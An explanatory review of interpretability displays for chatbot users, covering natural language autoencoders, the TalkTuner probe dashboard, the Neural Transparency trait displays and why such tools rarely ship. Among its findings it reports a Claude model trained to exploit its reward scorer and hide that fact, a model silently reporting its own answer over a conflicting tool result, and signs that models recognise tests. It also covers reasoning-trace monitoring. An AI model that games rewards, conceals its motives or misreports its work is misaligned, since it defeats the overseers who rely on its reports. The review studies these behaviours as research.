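In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that writes sentences instead of drawing a graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool's two language models. The verbalizer receives the activation (a list of numbers) at one layer and token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation.

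Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers can't directly train the verbalizer to be correct. They reward it for text that helps the reconstructor. The score is

1 − (average squared distance from the original activation to the rebuilt one) / (average squared distance from the original activation to the mean activation)

If the two averages are 0.3 and 1.0, the score is 0.7. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean activation every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The versions for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

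A high score doesn't prove that the text is true or even meaningful, because the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the text, reordering its points or translating it into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to come from the ordinary meaning of the words.

The verbalizer's writing style is not evidence of its accuracy either. Before the main training, both models were trained on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. The verbalizer therefore started by imitating plausible guesses about a model's thoughts, which introduces unknown biases, according to the paper.

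The tool's descriptions capture some information that affects the model's output. Given the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the tool's description of the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words in the description to fit a mouse, then had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

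A case involving a calculation is closer to what users might want to know. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that result, and an attribution graph supported this account. A log of the model's actions would have shown the tool call and the result of 492, but not that the answer came from somewhere else.

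### Invented details in the descriptions

The descriptions often contain false statements. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the description in the couplet example quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the passage did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check such statements against the original text. General themes were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true than those that appeared only once. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction score rose, so more training of the same kind may not solve the problem.

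The reconstructor is only weakly useful for filtering out errors. On average, deleting a true statement from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true.

Users could catch an invented jacket by rereading their conversation, but rereading wouldn't let them check a statement that the model suspects they are Russian. That example comes from a real case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a non-native speaker. The researchers later found faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Without such evidence, a reader can't tell whether a statement about the model's thinking describes the activation or is the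 verbalizer's inference. A probe is more limited because it tests only for a property that researchers chose in advance, but it leaves less room for invented details.

Patterns across many conversations are more reliable than individual descriptions. According to Anthropic, the descriptions indicated that Claude knew it was taking a test on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations. This supports using the tool to compare sets of conversations, though the rates don't measure how suspicious the model actually was.

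The amount of computation required also limits the tool. It generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing each token of a 400-token answer at just one layer would take about 200,000 tokens. The main stage of training the tool for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors. Anthropic has released versions for several open models, and Neuronpedia hosts a public demonstration.

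### Tests with users

Anthropic's two 2025 papers on attribution graphs and the 2026 paper on natural language autoencoders do not report testing whether their methods help end users rely on answers more appropriately or find more errors. Patel and colleagues judged their labels mainly with language models, and Birardi and Paulo judged theirs by testing whether changing the features changed the answer.

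The test closest to error detection used an AI agent as the investigator. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. The agent had to find the motive behind the behaviour. According to Anthropic, when the agent had no access to the training data, it succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% without them. Finding a hidden motive has little in common with checking a chatbot's answer about a medicine or a contract.

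Correct intermediate steps could make a wrong answer more convincing. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, the software found the right intermediate place for nearly all the questions, including some that Gemma answered incorrectly. If a model named Houston as the capital of the state containing Dallas, its graph could still show "Texas" prominently as a correct step. A user who saw this step might conclude that the model had reasoned correctly, just as people in other experiments accepted wrong answers more often after reading a fluent explanation.

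Software might be able to use the graph to find reasoning errors, so that users don't have to read it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) draws a graph for each step of a reasoning trace and looks for structural patterns that predict which steps are wrong. A chatbot could then show a simple warning beside a doubtful step, though this would have the same problems with false alarms and missed errors as colour coding.

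## Dashboards that show a model's internal state

A dashboard shows a few readings beside the chat, such as the model's estimate of the user's age, and updates them as the conversation continues. This is much less to read than an attribution graph, which can contain hundreds of features and explains only one word. A dashboard doesn't trace how the model reached an answer, but a user who sees that the model has classified them as a child might guess why its explanation of mortgages is so simple.

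Researchers have tested three prototypes with people. TalkTuner (2024) shows what the model assumes about the user. Neural Transparency (2025) and its successor (2026) show the chatbot's own traits, such as empathy and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

### How a probe reads the model's assumptions

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a dashboard built on Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta. The dashboard shows the model's internal estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

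Each reading comes from a linear probe, which multiplies every number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A function called σ then turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation, θ is the list of weights, and d is the number of values in the activation, which is 5,120 in this model. In a made-up example with two values, the activation is (1.5, 1) and the weights are (2, −1). The weighted sum is (2 × 1.5) + (−1 × 1) = 2, and σ(2) is about 88%. TalkTuner has a separate probe for each category, so one probe distinguishes older adults from everyone else and another does the same for children. By default, the dashboard shows the most likely category for each attribute.

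To train the probes, Chen and colleagues needed conversations with known facts about the user. They found no suitable real ones, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat generate 13,900 conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 guess the attribute from the text. Its guesses matched the intended label in 88% of cases for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it couldn't classify education reliably.

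To take a reading, the software adds an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", after the user's last message and applies the probe to the activation at the sentence's last token. The best probes were right 94% of the time for gender and 98% for age on invented conversations that Chen and colleagues had kept out of training. A probe can also reveal an assumption that the chatbot would refuse to state. When asked outright, the model declined to guess the user's gender in 88% of conversations. In one example, the middle layers pointed to the correct gender, but the last two layers replaced it with something noncommittal.

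The unfinished sentence is also a weakness because it steers the model toward gender, so the model's state at that point may differ from its state when it is recommending shoes. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the end of the user's own message, and these were slightly less accurate (91–96%).

### Changing the assumption

TalkTuner uses the second set of probes for its controls. When a user clicks an arrow to set an attribute to 0% or 100%, the software changes the activation and the chatbot rewrites its answer:

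new activation = old activation + N × v

The direction v comes from the probe's weights, and N sets the size of the change. In the two-number example, adding −0.5 × (2, −1) to the activation gives (0.5, 1.5). The total falls to −0.5, and the probability drops from 88% to 38%. TalkTuner makes this kind of change in ten layers and repeats it until the answer is complete.

Chen and colleagues tested the controls with 30 questions for each attribute. The model answered every question under two opposite settings, such as high and low socioeconomic status, and GPT-4 judged which answer suited which kind of user. GPT-4 was correct in 93–100% of cases, depending on the attribute. The settings could change the facts a user received as well as the tone. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with the user's status set to low, it said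 that no direct flights were available.

These tests are good evidence that the chosen directions affect the model's answers, because the question stayed the same. They are weaker evidence about how the model treats real people, because a strong push can produce activations that no ordinary conversation would. One control may also change several assumptions at once. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a different method on Llama 3.1 8B. Their pushes changed 78% of the model's predictions about the intended attribute, but also 37% of its predictions about 12 other attributes. If TalkTuner's controls have similar side effects, a user who lowers "socioeconomic status" may also lower the model's estimate of their education.

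### What 19 users discovered

Nineteen people used TalkTuner to plan a trip, choose a party outfit and design an exercise plan. Each tried an ordinary chat window, a dashboard without controls and one with controls. Sixteen were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology, so they weren't typical end users.

After six turns of conversation, the dashboard matched participants' own descriptions of their age, gender and education 78% of the time. Across all turns, it was correct 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The sample was small, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this gap may not be statistically significant. The dashboard misclassified three of the six women whose conversations lasted more than four turns. It classified one woman as a man with little schooling after she asked for camping ideas, and another the same way after she wrote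 that she didn't own any dresses.

A reading that is wrong about the user can still accurately show what the model assumes. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard listed him as female, so the reading apparently matched the model's assumption. Chen and colleagues saw this several times. The remaining 22% of readings could therefore include both wrong assumptions by the model and faulty readings by the probe. Users need to see the model's wrong assumptions but would be misled by faulty readings, and it isn't possible to tell from the study how many there were of each.

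Nearly half of the participants used the dashboard to identify biased answers. One had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Three participants got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

Ten participants linked their trust to the profile's accuracy, and some trusted the chatbot more because they could fix its mistakes. Others lost trust when they saw stereotypes. A woman who got better answers as a "man" said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match her profile, and she suspected the chatbot of withholding information from her.

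Participants were sensible to trust the chatbot less after finding that its answers depended on gender. The case for trusting it more is weaker, because a chatbot can correctly infer that a user is 25 and still recommend an unsafe exercise plan. The evidence comes mainly from interviews, and the study didn't measure whether participants accepted good advice and rejected bad advice.

Five participants called the display uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy, but participants still rated their wish to see the readings in future at 6.11 out of 7. One said that if the model was always making such assumptions, she would rather see and adjust them.

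### Whether the probes find a model of the user

Chen and colleagues take the accuracy of their probes as evidence that Llama has an internal model of the user, but the probes might be accurate even if it doesn't. A simple program that counts words could guess the age of someone who mentions a pension and three grandchildren. Llama's activations are computed from the same words, so a probe could succeed for the same reason.

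Chen and colleagues reply that the probes generally become more accurate in later layers, which suggests that they don't simply pick up the raw text. The gender probe also works on real writing. It reached 85% accuracy, averaged over men and women, on comments by 3,044 Reddit users, though real writing also contains clues to the writer's gender.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe with two reference points. The floor is what simple inputs already predict, and the ceiling is the best possible prediction from the full input. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe closes:

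(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe's accuracy alone can't establish that a model has formed a picture of the user, because a program that only counts words in the text may be nearly as accurate. Suppose a probe identifies users' age group 96% of the time, a word-counting program manages 94%, and the best possible result is 99%. The probe closes (96 − 94) / (99 − 94) = 40% of the gap between the word count and the best possible result. Garg made this comparison for four influential probing studies, including one on whether models represent their users' demographics, using a baseline computed from the text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, while the text largely explained others.

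This objection doesn't explain the Hawaii answer, because the wording stayed the same and only the activations changed. The controls are therefore better evidence for an internal user model than the probes' accuracy is. The percentages on the dashboard remain ambiguous, because a high reading for "older adult" might mean that the model is adapting its answer to an older person, or only that the user mentioned a pension.

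TalkTuner's probes were trained on invented conversations, so they may also be less accurate on real ones. Holmov and colleagues followed earlier research in training probes on prompts that contained explicit clues about the user. These probes scored 0.98–0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations. Probes based on natural conversations scored 0.66–0.72 on them. The test did not include TalkTuner's probes, and it compared probe readings with the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user, not with the user's real attributes. TalkTuner's 78% suggests that its probes worked better on real conversations, although that figure covers only 19 people and three kinds of task.

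A dashboard that shows only four demographic attributes also leaves out assumptions about the user that may matter more. Holmov and colleagues found that changing the model's belief about a user's intentions changed whether it refused the same harmful request. If a model refused someone's innocent question, showing them that it had guessed their age correctly would do little to explain the refusal.

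### Trait vectors and the projection score

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) presents a display for people who design their own chatbots. The designer writes a system prompt (standing instructions such as "be supportive and never judge"), and the display predicts how strongly the chatbot will show each trait in eight pairs of opposites, including empathetic and unempathetic, sycophantic and honest, and toxic and respectful. It draws the traits as wedges around a circle, with longer wedges for stronger traits.

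The predictions depend on trait vectors, which are directions in the activations. To find the one for empathy, Karny and colleagues had Claude write five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for compassion and the other for detachment. Claude also wrote 40 situations, such as a friend losing their job. Llama 3.2 3B responded to every situation under all ten prompts, giving 400 responses, and another model discarded those that didn't show the requested behaviour. The empathy vector is the average of the activations for the remaining empathetic responses minus the average for the unempathetic ones.

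If each activation had only two numbers, the averages might be (5, 3) for empathetic responses and (2, −1) for unempathetic ones. The trait vector v would be the first average minus the second, or (3, 4).

The software next takes the activation a at the last token of a new system prompt, before the chatbot has written anything, and calculates

s = a·v / ‖v‖²

The top of the fraction multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. The bottom is the squared length of v. If a is (6, −2), the calculation is

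s = (6 × 3 + (−2) × 4) / (3² + 4²) = 10 / 25 = 0.4

So the part of a that points in the direction of v is 0.4 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6). The rest of a, (4.8, −3.6), is at right angles to v and has no effect on the score, although it is three times as long as the first part. It may contain information about other traits, the topic or the language of the prompt.

The software then rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1, dividing positive scores by the highest score in a set of test prompts and negative ones by the lowest. It labels positive scores "empathetic" and negative ones "unempathetic", but zero isn't necessarily neutral. In the example, the average empathetic response would score 1.08 and the average unempathetic one 0.08. The display would label the prompt's 0.4 empathetic even though it is closer to the unempathetic average. The rescaling doesn't move zero, and neither Neural Transparency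 paper describes a step that would move it to the midpoint between the two kinds of response. A change in the score may therefore be more meaningful than the label.

Karny and colleagues checked the scores by having Claude write prompts that asked for each trait at five levels, from weak to strong. They then measured how closely the scores followed a straight line as the level rose, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for none. R² was 0.73–0.90 for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 0.56–0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement. It was lowest, at 0.34, for hallucination, so the display was least reliable on whether the chatbot would make things up, which is probably what many users would most want to know.

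### Designing a chatbot with and without the display

Eighty online participants each designed a chatbot for emotional support and talked to it for ten minutes. Before chatting, 42 saw the display and the other 38 saw only a list of traits and definitions. Everyone could revise the system prompt.

Before seeing any display, participants predicted how strongly their prompt would produce each trait. Their predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic and serious, than the scores indicated.

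For all 15 traits, though, participants who predicted a higher level tended to have chatbots with higher scores. The correlation for empathy was 0.68. Participants could apparently judge whose prompt was more empathetic but not where it would fall on the software's scale. That scale depends on the position of zero and on the most extreme prompts in the researchers' test set, and participants could not know either. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting coarse ratings into scores may also have made the predictions look more extreme than people intended.

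| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after chatting (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.60 |
| Reached the character they wanted (1–7) | 5.97 | 6.21 |
| Versions of the system prompt | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant (p = .042), at 0.46 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Participants with the display didn't revise their prompts significantly more often or produce chatbots with different traits, and they weren't more confident about predicting unintended behaviour. Participants made no new trait predictions after the display appeared, so the study can't show whether their predictions became more accurate.

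Even the effect on trust is doubtful. The group with the display already reported slightly higher trust before chatting, and the change in trust during the chat didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = .437). Karny and colleagues also compared the groups on nine other questionnaire measures. If the display affected none of the ten measures and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below .05 would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The measures overlap, so the true chance is probably lower, but a single p-value of .042 is still weak evidence.

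Both groups ended up with similar chatbots, so any increase in trust from the display had little basis in the chatbots. Participants still rated the display 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again.

### A display that updates during the conversation

The first display predicted a chatbot's traits from the system prompt alone, but a chatbot's behaviour can change during a conversation. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, therefore recalculated the scores after every user message. They also switched to a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and to six traits, each paired with its opposite: empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy, sophistication and roboticness.

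The study had 246 participants and two sessions. In the first session, nobody saw any scores. In the second, the researchers assigned people at random to one of three conditions:

| Condition | Participants | What they saw in the second session |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 81 | A list of traits with definitions |
| Static | 85 | Scores calculated from the system prompt, which never changed |
| Live | 80 | Scores that updated after each message, a chart of past scores, and a notice of the largest change |

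Each participant talked for ten minutes to an ordinary assistant in one session and to a bolder chatbot that would play any character in the other. They rated the six traits before and after each conversation. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and calculated an error for each person:

error = √(average of (rating − activation score)² over the six traits)

Someone who missed five traits by 0.3 and one by 1.0 would have an error of √((5 × 0.09 + 1) / 6) ≈ 0.49. Karny and colleagues call a low error "good calibration", but calibration has a different meaning for confidence scores.

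The main measure of error compared the ratings after the conversation with the average score over all turns. By this measure, the two groups with a display had lower errors than the control group (d = −0.36, p = .008). If the errors follow a bell curve, the average person with a display did better than about 64% of the control group. Errors were also lower with the live display than with the static one (d = −0.32, p = .037).

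| Ratings and the scores they were compared with | Either display against control | Live against static |
|---|---|---|
| Before chatting, with the starting scores | d = −0.49 | – |
| After chatting, with the starting scores | d = −0.34 | Not significant |
| After chatting, with the final scores | d = −0.35 | Not significant |
| After chatting, with the average scores | d = −0.36 | d = −0.32 |

Live updating thus showed an advantage in only one of the three comparisons made after the conversation. Karny and colleagues argue that this was the right main measure because they had asked people to judge the conversation as a whole. That is reasonable, but they did not preregister the study, so outsiders can't verify that they chose the measure before seeing the results. They recommend preregistering future replications.

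The live condition also added the updating scores, the chart and the notices together, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. Participants rated the live display as significantly less clear than the static one, although they consulted it more often.

Both Neural Transparency studies come from the same three researchers, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. The second study doesn't replicate the first, because it used a different model, different traits and a different task.

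### Rising confidence in the control group

Participants also rated how well they could predict a chatbot's behaviour, before the first session and after the second. The control group's rating rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (p = .046), and its trust rose by 0.27 (p = .014). The groups with a display showed no increase. Karny and colleagues suggest that the displays limited overconfidence.

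But a significant rise in one group and no significant rise in another don't prove that the groups differ. That requires a direct comparison of the changes, which the paper doesn't report but which can be roughly estimated. The control group's confidence rose by 0.41 (p = .046), which implies a standard error of about 0.20. If the 165 people with a display didn't change on average, and their answers varied as much as the control group's, the difference between the groups would be 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.25 and a p-value of about .10. The same calculation for trust gives a p-value of about .04. The evidence that displays restrained people's confidence is therefore weak, and the evidence that they restrained trust is borderline, unless ratings in the display groups fell.

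It is also unclear whether the control group was overconfident. Karny and colleagues consider its extra confidence unjustified because its ratings didn't get closer to the activation scores, but after two conversations, people may well have become better at predicting what a chatbot would write.

### Scoring users against the display

The most serious problem with the study is that the researchers showed two groups the activation scores, then graded everyone's ratings by how closely they matched those same scores. If the researchers had shown random numbers instead and graded everyone against those, the people who saw them would probably still have done better than those who didn't.

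The experiment would still be informative if the scores match independent judgements of the chatbot's behaviour. If they don't, showing them could make people worse at judging it while appearing to help. For example, in a hypothetical conversation, the average empathy score is −0.4, but people who read the replies without seeing any scores would rate them +0.6.

| | User's rating | Distance from the activation score | Distance from the independent readers |
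|---|---|---|---|
| Without display | +0.7 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| With display | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The display has cut this user's error by more than half on the study's measure, but has made the error six times as large by the readers' standard.

Karny and colleagues reply that participants couldn't simply copy the answer, because they had to judge a whole conversation and no single reading showed the average. This is partly convincing for the ratings after the conversation. People with the live display had to combine many readings, and their success shows that they could follow it. But combining readings doesn't require any understanding of the chatbot, especially when a chart shows the score for every turn. The reply doesn't apply to the ratings before the conversation, when participants had the starting scores beside the rating form. That comparison produced the largest effect, and Karny and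 colleagues describe it as mainly a check that people understood the display.

To validate the scores, they also had Claude write 100 system prompts for each trait, ten at each of ten levels. The scores followed the requested levels closely, with an R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits, much better than in the first study. Three people, one of them an author, then rated 60 of the prompts and were off by about one level on average.

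This validation shows that the scores respond to instructions, so the empathy score rises if a system prompt asks for more empathy. But the three people rated the prompts, not the chatbot's replies, so the check doesn't show that a reply with a high score seems empathetic to a reader. It also doesn't establish where zero should be. Adding the same amount to every score would leave R² unchanged but would change every participant's error, because the study compared ratings and scores directly.

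In the first session, without a display, people's ratings were further from the scores after ten minutes of conversation than before it. The average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing chatbot. Karny and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's text doesn't reveal its internal state. But the scores may also not measure what people mean by empathy or honesty, so that seeing more of the chatbot's behaviour moves people's ratings further from the scores. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

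### Kind replies with an unempathetic score

One participant with the live display asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator. The participant looked at the display but preferred to judge the replies by reading them. They found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest rating for empathy, +1, although the empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38.

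Karny and colleagues treat this as a mistake that the display could have prevented. They acknowledge that the replies seemed supportive, but they regard the activations as a better guide to the model's behaviour. They argue more generally that a model can favour agreeing with a user over being accurate without this being obvious from the text. That is a good reason to look beyond the text for sycophancy, because a user who hears what they want to hear may not notice that anything is wrong.

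The argument is less persuasive for empathy. If someone asks for advice and receives kind, useful replies, it isn't clear what they have misjudged. A negative score might matter if it predicted colder replies later in the conversation, but the study didn't test this.

The score may also have reflected the subject of the conversation. The software measures it at the end of the user's message, before the reply, so it could pick up the topic much as TalkTuner's probes could pick up a mention of a pension. For another participant, who had the static display, the empathy score fell from +0.08 to −0.65 when the conversation turned to retirement accounts, a subject that doesn't call for much sympathy. But that participant also found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring", so the score matched a human impression that the static display had not shown.

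A third participant expected an empathetic chatbot. After watching the live scores through nine questions about politics and savings, the participant gave a final rating of −0.4, close to the average score of −0.46. Karny and colleagues present this as successful learning. But the participant described watching the percentages and comparing them between questions, so the final rating could have come from the display alone.

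People who hadn't seen the scores could have rated the replies in all three conversations. If they had agreed with the display that the audiobook advice was cold, the participant who trusted the text would have been wrong. If they had found the advice kind, the display would have been misleading, and the participants who followed it most closely would still have received the best marks for calibration.

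## Why few of these tools reach end users

Dashboards such as TalkTuner exist only as research prototypes, and most other displays that read a model's activations are also unavailable to ordinary users. The main chatbots do offer some explanatory displays, so the shortage is mainly of displays based on activations.

### Which displays people can already use

By October 2026, people using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini could ask for a written explanation, follow links when the chatbot had searched the web, and often read a summary of its reasoning. ChatGPT's Memory Sources also listed stored personal details. A rough form of colour coding reached the public in September 2023, when Google gave Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, a button that compared an answer with search results. It highlighted statements in green if the results seemed to support them, and in orange if the results seemed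 to contradict them or the search found nothing relevant.

| Display | In the main chatbots | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanations | Yes | Almost any chatbot |
| Links to web sources | Yes, when the chatbot searches | AI search engines |
| Stored personal details | In ChatGPT | – |
| Reasoning traces | Usually only a summary | Full traces from open models such as DeepSeek-R1 |
| Colour coding for doubtful passages | Rarely | Research prototypes |
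| Heatmaps of influential words | Apparently not | LLM Analyzer and CafGa |
| Training text that matches the answer | Apparently not | OLMoTrace, and Clarity by invitation |
| Attribution graphs | Apparently not | Neuronpedia and *circuit-tracer*, for selected open models |
| Dashboards of the model's internal state | Apparently not | Research prototypes |

The displays that chatbots offer all consist of text that the model wrote or that the surrounding software gave it. Producing them doesn't require interpreting activations or searching the training data. Some tools that do, such as OLMoTrace and Neuronpedia, are open to anyone with a browser. But they explain the answers of a few open models, and most people use closed ones.

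### Closed models and what outsiders can reach

A closed model runs on its provider's computers, and users receive only its output. Developers who use its API sometimes also get token probabilities, which are enough for simple colour coding. But they don't get activations, so they can't use probes, attribution graphs or natural language autoencoders.

Limited access to model internals affects large companies as well as individuals. *Beyond the black box* (Bochman, 2026) summarises a talk by Hariom Tatsat, who works on AI at the bank Barclays. The summary lists as a limitation that methods for reading a model's internals are currently more feasible for open-weight models than for closed commercial ones. A bank that rents a closed model therefore has much the same difficulty inspecting it as someone with a free account.

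Most of these tools require access to a model's internals, but lack of access can't be the only reason they are scarce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can read every activation in their own models, yet they offer users few such tools. Developers who run open models have full access to the weights, but they haven't made dashboards a common feature of their chatbots either.

### What the displays cost

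The labor and computation required are a good explanation for why some displays rarely reach end users, but a poor one for others. A researcher needs one to two hours to label an attribution graph for a single token, so nobody could do this by hand for millions of conversations. Heatmaps based on removing words also take a lot of computation.

A probe, by contrast, takes very little computation to run. Each of TalkTuner's probes has only 5,120 weights. The model they read has 13 billion and uses nearly all of them for every token, so one probe reading adds less than a millionth to the computation for one token. Even a few dozen readings per message would add almost nothing to the bill.

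Most of the work on a dashboard comes before its release. Developers have to collect conversations with known labels, train the probes and check them on real users. They would probably have to repeat at least the training and checking for each new model, because the same direction in the activations may not represent the same thing in another model. Companies that release several models a year would therefore have to redo this work several times a year.

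Labelling neurons may become much easier. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. It had seemed to mix several concepts, but he now interprets it as a detector of pointy objects.

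Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what such a neuron does, because it may play another role in combination with other neurons. It is also unclear whether the approach works on much larger models. Even a correct label such as "pointy objects" would mean little to someone who wants to know why a chatbot recommended a particular loan.

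### Why companies withhold reasoning and training data

When a company hides a model's reasoning traces, it does so by choice, since the text already exists and neither access nor cost is an obstacle. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), it cited "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring" as its reasons for not showing the traces.

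OpenAI wanted to read the model's reasoning traces for signs of bad behaviour, such as attempts to manipulate the user. If it trained the model to make its traces follow OpenAI's content rules, the model might learn to leave those signs out. OpenAI therefore decided against this training, but it also didn't want users to see text that might break the rules. On this argument, hiding the traces from users helps to keep them informative for the company's monitors.

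The concern about competitors is also realistic. A rival can collect a model's traces and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. In 2025, DeepSeek greatly improved the reasoning of smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples generated with its own model, DeepSeek-R1. Anyone who could read R1's full traces could have done something similar. A summary is less useful for copying because it leaves out most of the steps.

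Anthropic's choices suggest that companies can quickly change their minds about what to show users. In February 2025 it let users read the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three months later, with Claude 4, it began using a smaller model to summarise long traces, although it was still technically possible to show them in full. Its developer documentation lists preventing misuse as a reason for the summaries.

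Companies give similar reasons for withholding training data. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) left out how the company built the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Copyright law probably adds to this reluctance. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A tool like OLMoTrace would help copyright owners find out whether their work was in a model's training data. Companies don't usually mention this risk when they explain their secrecy, so its importance is an inference.

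All these reasons apply to raw text that others could copy or use in court, but they are much weaker for a dashboard with four or five readings. A competitor would learn little from seeing that a chatbot had estimated a user's age as 30, so secrecy doesn't explain why such readings are missing.

### When a misleading display is worse than none

A better reason for caution with internal readings is that they can be wrong in ways users can't detect. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers became less confident in the labels they gave to features. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Teams that mapped the same model also reported different results. If a chatbot displayed "God" beside an answer about a mountain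 view, a user couldn't tell that the label was too narrow.

Presentation could make this worse. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which misleading visual cues often persuaded people more than errors in text did. People were doubly misled when the visual and written explanations were both wrong, but were more likely to question the AI when the two conflicted. A polished chart of a model's state might therefore do more harm than a clumsy sentence with the same mistake.

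Even accurate explanations can make people rely on a system too much. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, participants who reported more trust and found the explanations more useful were less likely to reject correct advice but also less likely to reject wrong advice, and the two effects cancelled out.

Fear of misleading people can't be the whole explanation, because companies already offer written explanations and reasoning traces in some form, and these can mislead people too. Companies probably offer them anyway because the model generates them as ordinary text, which looks natural in a chat. To offer a dashboard, a company has to build something new and vouch for what it shows.

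Companies may also have a commercial reason not to offer these tools. Some TalkTuner users lost trust in the chatbot when they saw the stereotypes it applied to them. Someone who cares about fairness would count this as a success, but few companies would want to pay for a feature that reveals their product's biases. No public evidence shows how much this deters them.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

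A company deciding which display to offer would find little research to guide it. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers about explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 mentioned any evaluation by people in the title or abstract. The researchers read these, removed 16 that were off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their method on people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

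The true share is almost certainly higher. To be among the 253, a paper needed a word such as "human" or "user" closely followed by one such as "evaluation", "experiment", "feedback" or "interview". The list didn't include "study", so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". The researchers didn't check the other 18,001 papers by hand. They point out that even if their figure were ten times too low, 93% of papers would still lack such a test.

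Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated explanations with users. *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions* (Belosevic, 2025) reviewed research on how users can control whether a language model is trustworthy. At the last stage of selection, it excluded 713 of 773 otherwise eligible papers because they left user studies for future work, so only 60 (7.8%) remained. The two reviews cover different kinds of paper, so their percentages can't be averaged, but both suggest that most methods are not tested with users.

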